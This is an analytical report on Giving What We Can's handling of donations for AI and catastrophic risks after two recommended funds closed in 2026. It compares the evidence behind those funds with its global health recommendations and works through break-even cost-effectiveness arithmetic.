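Both funds that GWWC recommended announced in 2026 that they were closing. Longview Philanthropy says it is closing its *Emerging Challenges Fund* for lack of time, because a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors. It now refers the fund's more than 2,000 donors to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, which used to send half its money to Longview.

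The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also wanted to do other things. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them writes that many other funders have entered AI safety since 2017. Some of the grants this manager found most exciting, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, were legally complex and carried legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The managers thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so they didn't hand its name to a new team.

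The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026, took its place. It typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for early-stage work, mainly on reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Giving What We Can's page *Transformative AI Fund* lists the fund as supported but not recommended, because it has new full-time managers, a narrower remit and no track record yet. This seems right, because if the old fund's record was due to its managers, it isn't evidence of how well a different team will do.

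GWWC does see one good sign, which is that the old fund's managers gave the new one roughly $1 million instead of making grants with it themselves. They know the field well, so their confidence is some evidence in the new fund's favor, but the manager who announced the old fund's closure also plans to advise the new fund and wanted it to have money from the start. Lowe Lundin, who leads the new fund, was one of the reviewers of GWWC's AI page in 2021. It's a small field, and GWWC should mention the connection when it evaluates the fund.

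The roughly $1 million was about a quarter of what the old fund had left. Its managers planned to distribute the rest to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share evaluations and fund grants jointly. One commenter warned that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. GWWC paid the Long-Term Future Fund as late as July 2026. If that money was still unspent, part of it may have gone to the Transformative AI Fund, which GWWC doesn't yet recommend.

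### What happens to a donation made now

Giving What We Can (GWWC) wanted to evaluate several replacements in 2026. It approached eight, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. GWWC's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) sets December as the target for results. On 5 December, the only fund that GWWC's *Best Charities* listed for catastrophic risks was the Risks and Resilience Fund. It didn't list the nuclear fund or any other outside fund in that area.

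The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund would do little for someone worried about AI, even if it got good results. According to Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, it pays for things like war games and research on how to avoid accidental escalation. The page mentions AI mainly as something that could confuse leaders in a crisis. Donors may also find the fund hard to follow. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes the nuclear fund as a private fund that reports to donors, not the public, which lets Longview support riskier or confidential projects.

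What happens to a donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund depends on when GWWC received it:

- **Before October 2026:** it goes to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds.
- **From October 2026:** some may go to the nuclear fund, if GWWC decides to rely on it. GWWC will hold the rest until it finishes a new set of evaluations in early 2027.
- **From the second quarter of 2027:** GWWC expects to make grants every quarter again.

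Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give all the money to the nuclear fund, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk and its donors disagree about what matters most. It would rather wait than make a less informed choice. EA Funds has already agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, which should have made enough grants by the time of the evaluation for Giving What We Can to assess.

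However, if Ransohoff is right that the next 12 to 18 months matter most for building new organisations, waiting several months would use up much of that time. GWWC advises donors who want their money to move sooner to consider the Transformative AI Fund, the nuclear fund or the Founders Pledge fund, all of which it lists but does not recommend. The Transformative AI Fund looks like the best of the three for a donor who cares mainly about AI and will accept an unproven team. The pooled fund makes more sense for someone who wants GWWC to check first.

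It's also possible that nothing will pass in 2027. In that case, GWWC's researchers expect to consult experts and then choose projects themselves until they find an evaluator they can rely on. That would be a big change for the team, which in 2023 called its limited expertise a significant weakness.

### Pages that disagree

Giving What We Can recommends different places to donate on different pages. In March 2026, it still recommended CHAI and GovAI in the main text of its AI page, more than two years after it had stopped recommending individual charities in this area. On its page for the whole cause area, it still recommended the Emerging Challenges Fund in late August. That mistake would have done little harm, since Longview's final round included donations already in progress if Giving What We Can received them by 30 September.

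Old links can also mislead donors, because the web address that once led to the Long-Term Future Fund now leads to the Transformative AI Fund. A notice at the top of the page does explain that the new fund has a different team and that GWWC hasn't evaluated it.

The page for the Risks and Resilience Fund is inconsistent. In a November 2026 note there, Giving What We Can explained that both funds it used to support were closing and that it would probably hold some donations into 2027. Yet it still described quarterly grants in the summary above the note, and further down it told donors to choose one of "our three recommended funds (including this one)", although the other two were the funds that were closing.

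The landing page for Rational Animations viewers is a bigger problem, because it is for people who are new to GWWC and unlikely to read anything else on the site. In early September, GWWC told them that "donations are granted out quarterly" and that its researchers had vetted the best options in the area. It especially encouraged recurring donations. If someone started a monthly gift that week, their September payment would have gone to the closing funds' last grant rounds, but much of what they gave from October onwards could sit with GWWC until the spring.

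## How does the AI material differ from the global health material?

As of December 2026, Giving What We Can recommends four health charities and tells donors roughly what their money will buy at each. For $6, Against Malaria Foundation can provide a net that covers two people for two years. Malaria Consortium can protect a child through the malaria season for $7. A year of vitamin A from Helen Keller Intl costs $2, and New Incentives spends $146 to get a child all the routine vaccinations.

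Giving What We Can also says on its income calculator (figures last checked in November 2026) that saving a life, the outcome most donors care about, costs about $5,500. That is far more than $7 because most children who take the malaria medicine would have survived the season without it.

GWWC gives no equivalent price for AI, whether on its long AI page, on its pages for GovAI and the whole catastrophic-risk area, or in its list of best charities. If it had even a rough figure that it believed, it would probably publish it, because it does so elsewhere. For one of its animal welfare funds, it says that $10 can protect "dozens or hundreds" of animals.

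### Where the health prices come from

Akhil Bansal, who wrote Giving What We Can's main page on global health, explains how a randomised controlled trial can be used to estimate a health programme's cost-effectiveness. Researchers give a treatment to a random half of a group and compare the two halves afterwards. They can count the difference in lives saved or in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health. Dividing the programme's cost by the health it adds gives the cost per life saved or DALY prevented. Bansal admits that a trial doesn't fully capture what happens in practice, since a programme's costs can change with its size.

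The AI page has expert surveys, analogies and examples of misbehaving software, but donors couldn't use any of these to work out how much safety a dollar buys. The confidence of the claims differs accordingly. Bansal says people who give to the Against Malaria Foundation can be "reasonably confident" that each $5 will provide a net, whereas Townsend thinks AI work is worth trying but isn't sure how fruitful it will be.

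The health material has weak spots too. Bansal's figures of $5 for a net and $3,000 to $5,000 to save a life are out of date. Some of the health money also goes to projects with no estimated cost per life saved. Giving What We Can's *Global Health and Wellbeing Fund* page shows that its pooled health fund passes its money to GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which backs riskier work as well as nets and vitamins. An early instalment of that money probably helped pay for a $20,000 workshop to plan a trial of village cash grants in Malawi. A workshop like that can lead to a trial that can show whether the idea works, but AI safety has no such final step.

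The two causes also help different people. Bansal writes about the roughly 700 million people who lived on less than $1.90 a day as of 2021, and GWWC aims the health fund at donors who "care about helping people who are living today". The AI page is about everyone alive and everyone who might ever live. That includes the donor, who isn't protected by a malaria net in Nigeria but would die in a global catastrophe like anyone else. GWWC does recognise that some people give to this cause for the sake of those alive today, in its explanation of how it evaluates evaluators.

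### What the pages share

Both pages apply the same three tests, and both rely on the scale of the problem to make up for a weak case on neglectedness. Bansal notes that rich countries provide over $160 billion a year in aid. That's about 4,000 times the $40 million that Townsend counts for AI risk in 2019, although only a small part of the aid goes to health. Bansal still calls global health neglected "relative to the scale of the problem", and Townsend makes the same argument about AI. It's hard to think of a very large problem that would fail this version of the test.

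Both pages also have a section on why a donor might choose another cause, but the health page's section is less useful to someone deciding between malaria and AI. Bansal responds to two complaints about aid. The first is that health programmes are a "Band-Aid" that doesn't address the causes of poverty. Bansal replies that donors can support both kinds of work and that healthier countries are better placed to reform themselves. The second is that aid can be paternalistic. Bansal agrees that governments have misused aid, but points out that Angus Deaton, an economist who often criticises it, thinks vaccines and malaria drugs have done enormous good. Donors who are still worried can give to GiveDirectly, which sends unconditional cash to poor people.

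The only passage in favour of future-focused causes comes earlier, in the discussion of trials, where Bansal says there is "certainly a tradeoff" between a more definite impact and a "less certain (but potentially greater)" one in an area that is harder to quantify. Bansal doesn't mention AI or future generations there. Townsend concedes much more to global health on the AI page than Bansal does to future-focused causes.

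GWWC leaves the choice to the donor's "worldview", its word for a set of values and starting assumptions. In a Q&A in November 2023, its researchers listed beliefs that might lead someone to choose global health, such as putting people before animals, distrusting very theoretical plans, and placing a high value on saving lives or raising incomes. Townsend acknowledged that deciding which worldviews were plausible enough to serve was "a subjective judgement". Townsend would have suggested that a donor with $1 million who wanted to defer to GWWC completely split the money equally between the three cause areas.

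Townsend's personal donations would probably all have gone to the Risks and Resilience Fund, even though few people knew the weaknesses in the evidence better. This is a reminder that weak evidence doesn't settle the question, and it means donors can't infer what GWWC's researchers believe from the site's even-handed presentation of the causes.

### Checking models and checking processes

When Giving What We Can evaluated GiveWell in 2023, it was able to check GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, and it reported that they "stood up to our quality checks" and were remarkably even-handed. It found mostly minor problems in the reasoning and more serious ones in how GiveWell explained it. It also found that the results depended heavily on subjective judgement, especially about how much saving a life is worth compared with improving one, and in GiveWell's estimates for treating parasitic worms.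 So the $5,500 figure depends partly on GiveWell's values, and reasonable people could arrive at a different figure.

For the catastrophic-risk funds, GWWC mostly judged how the grantmakers worked, and Townsend concluded only that Longview's grants seemed "plausibly highly cost-effective". Judging the process is reasonable when nobody can measure the results, but a careful process can still produce grants that achieve nothing, and GWWC would have no way of knowing.

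A rejection in 2024 shows how much this matters. Giving What We Can, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, decided not to recommend a global health fund run by Founders Pledge. The fund aimed for grants at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GWWC checked three and found serious problems in all of them:

- In the first, someone had typed an extra zero. Correcting it cut the estimate from 42 times GiveDirectly to 12.
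- The second overestimated the benefit by about 50%, because it applied the death rate for all children to a treatment that only helped those above a certain age. The corrected figure fell below ten.
- The third assumed a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely, without enough justification. At 25%, the figure Founders Pledge itself used six months later, the grant missed the target.

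Longview had no such target and no standard measure of a grant's benefits, so GWWC couldn't have found a mistake like the extra zero in its work. Founders Pledge had written its assumptions down, and in effect this was part of the reason it lost a recommendation.

GWWC also compares evaluators with the alternatives in their own cause area, which makes it much harder for an evaluator to qualify in health. A recommended health charity and a recommended AI fund have therefore passed quite different tests. The research director of Founders Pledge doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could pass in health. GWWC disagreed and said that rough estimates were fine if they were cautious enough. For causes with only one evaluator, GWWC's researchers had accepted in the 2023 session that the evaluator's recommendations might be the best available "even if we weren't particularly impressed by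 the quality of the work".

### What would $10,000 have to achieve?

Donors can still work out how much an AI donation would need to achieve to be as cost-effective as a global health donation. The arithmetic here is this report's, not GWWC's.

At $5,500 a life, $10,000 saves about 1.8 lives. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. If a donation lowers the chance of everyone dying by some amount *p*, it saves 8.3 billion × *p* lives in expectation, meaning on average across all the ways things could turn out. The two donations are equal when

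*p* = 1.8 ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 2.2 in 10 billion.

On the same basis, the $40 million spent on AI risk in 2019 would have had to cut the chance of extinction by a little under one in a million. The required cut should be somewhat larger for a donor who counts years of life, since a small child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average person.

Nobody can measure a change in extinction risk as small as 2.2 in 10 billion, though some donors will assume that any decent project can achieve it. There are no past human extinctions to count, and researchers can't observe what would have happened without the donation. Even if they could experiment on copies of Earth, they would need billions of them to detect the difference. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome range from zero to more than 10%, a spread over 400 million times as wide as the change in question.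 Experts also disagree about whether some grants do good or harm, so a donation might even increase the risk.

People can estimate a donation's effect by multiplying guesses. Suppose the risk is 5% and $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of it. Proportionally, a $10,000 donation would then reduce the risk by 5 in a billion, about 23 times the amount needed. If the risk is instead 0.1% and $1 billion would remove only a thousandth of it, the same donation would achieve about 1/22 of the amount needed. Neither set of guesses is unreasonable, and no experiment could show which is closer to the truth.

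Counting future people lowers the bar. If they bring the total at stake to 830 billion, a hundred times today's population, the donation only has to cut the risk by 2.2 in a trillion. Even the more pessimistic guesses would then favour AI, by a factor of more than four. But the size of the future population is one more guess, and a donor who makes it large enough can get AI to win whatever the other numbers are. (Someone who expects the future to be bad would get a different answer again.)

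The optimistic guesses show that a donor can take the risk seriously without considering future people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that standard cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify a focus on AI.

### A price from New Zealand

*AI Safety*, by Effective Altruism New Zealand, does give a cost per life. It puts AI safety work at $1.06 to $1,200 per life saved "in expectation", compared with about $4,500 for GiveWell's top charities, and concludes that donating to AI safety could be 4 to 4,480 times as effective.

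The group gives no source, method or date for the range. The 4,480 doesn't follow from the group's own figures, since $4,500 divided by $1.06 is about 4,245. For references, the group sends readers to an 80,000 Hours profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which calls its estimate of the total risk an "overall guess" and says the writers are "very uncertain" about it.

If the group counted only people alive today, its range implies that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cost between about $880,000 and about $1 billion. At the low end, the $40 million from 2019 would have cut extinction risk by nearly half a percentage point in a single year, which is very hard to believe of a field that was still working out what its problems were. The group may have counted future people, which would make the low figure easier to reach, but it doesn't say.

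The group's highest estimate of the cost per life saved is also a problem, because it still makes AI safety almost four times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The pessimistic guesses above imply a cost of about $120,000 per life, a hundred times that estimate. An honest range would have to include such figures, and would then be too wide to help anyone choose. GWWC is therefore better off giving no cost per life than using the group's range.

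### Is the gap in rigour growing?

In December 2024, a commenter, huw, raised the difference in standards under the post in which Giving What We Can and colleagues announced that year's results. Partly because of GWWC's messaging, huw had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund was at least comparable to GiveWell, until reading posts on the EA Forum and looking into what the fund paid for. huw suggested a small label for riskier options. Another commenter, Elliot Davies, worried that animal welfare and global development would get "increasingly rigorous" while the catastrophic-risk area didn't benefit in the same way.

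Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, replied that its goal was to help donors do the most good by their own worldview, and that someone very worried about AI would still want to give to these funds even if GWWC knew less about them than about GiveWell. Townsend also feared that a warning label could make the funds look worse than they were. Aidan Whitfield, a GWWC researcher, answered Davies that evaluations put pressure on every cause area, because an evaluator that fails to improve can lose its recommendation to one that does.

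Whitfield's mechanism has worked for animals. In 2023, GWWC declined to recommend Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme. The programme's staff made several changes in response (Animal Charity Evaluators, 2024), and GWWC recommended it a year later. GWWC also returned to global health. According to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, it checked three more of GiveWell's evaluations and found progress on all three weaknesses it had identified in 2023. GWWC spent about 20 researcher-days on each organisation for the 2025 evaluations, double the earlier figure.

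Giving What We Can (GWWC) never re-evaluated the two catastrophic-risk funds, so Davies was right, going by the record. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed re-evaluating them among GWWC's next priorities, but both funds announced their closure first. GWWC can't force a fund to stay open, though, and it does insist on evaluating the Transformative AI Fund afresh.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) has less excuse for ignoring huw's suggestion in its AI material than in its global health material. At the top of its list of best charities, it tells donors that "thousands of hours of rigorous research" back the charities below. That is fair for health, where GiveWell alone spends over 20,000 hours a year on research. For catastrophic risks, GWWC spent about 20 days on its own checking in 2023. The list's entry for these risks calls them "hard-to-measure", but a donor could easily miss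 that this applies to the recommendation too.
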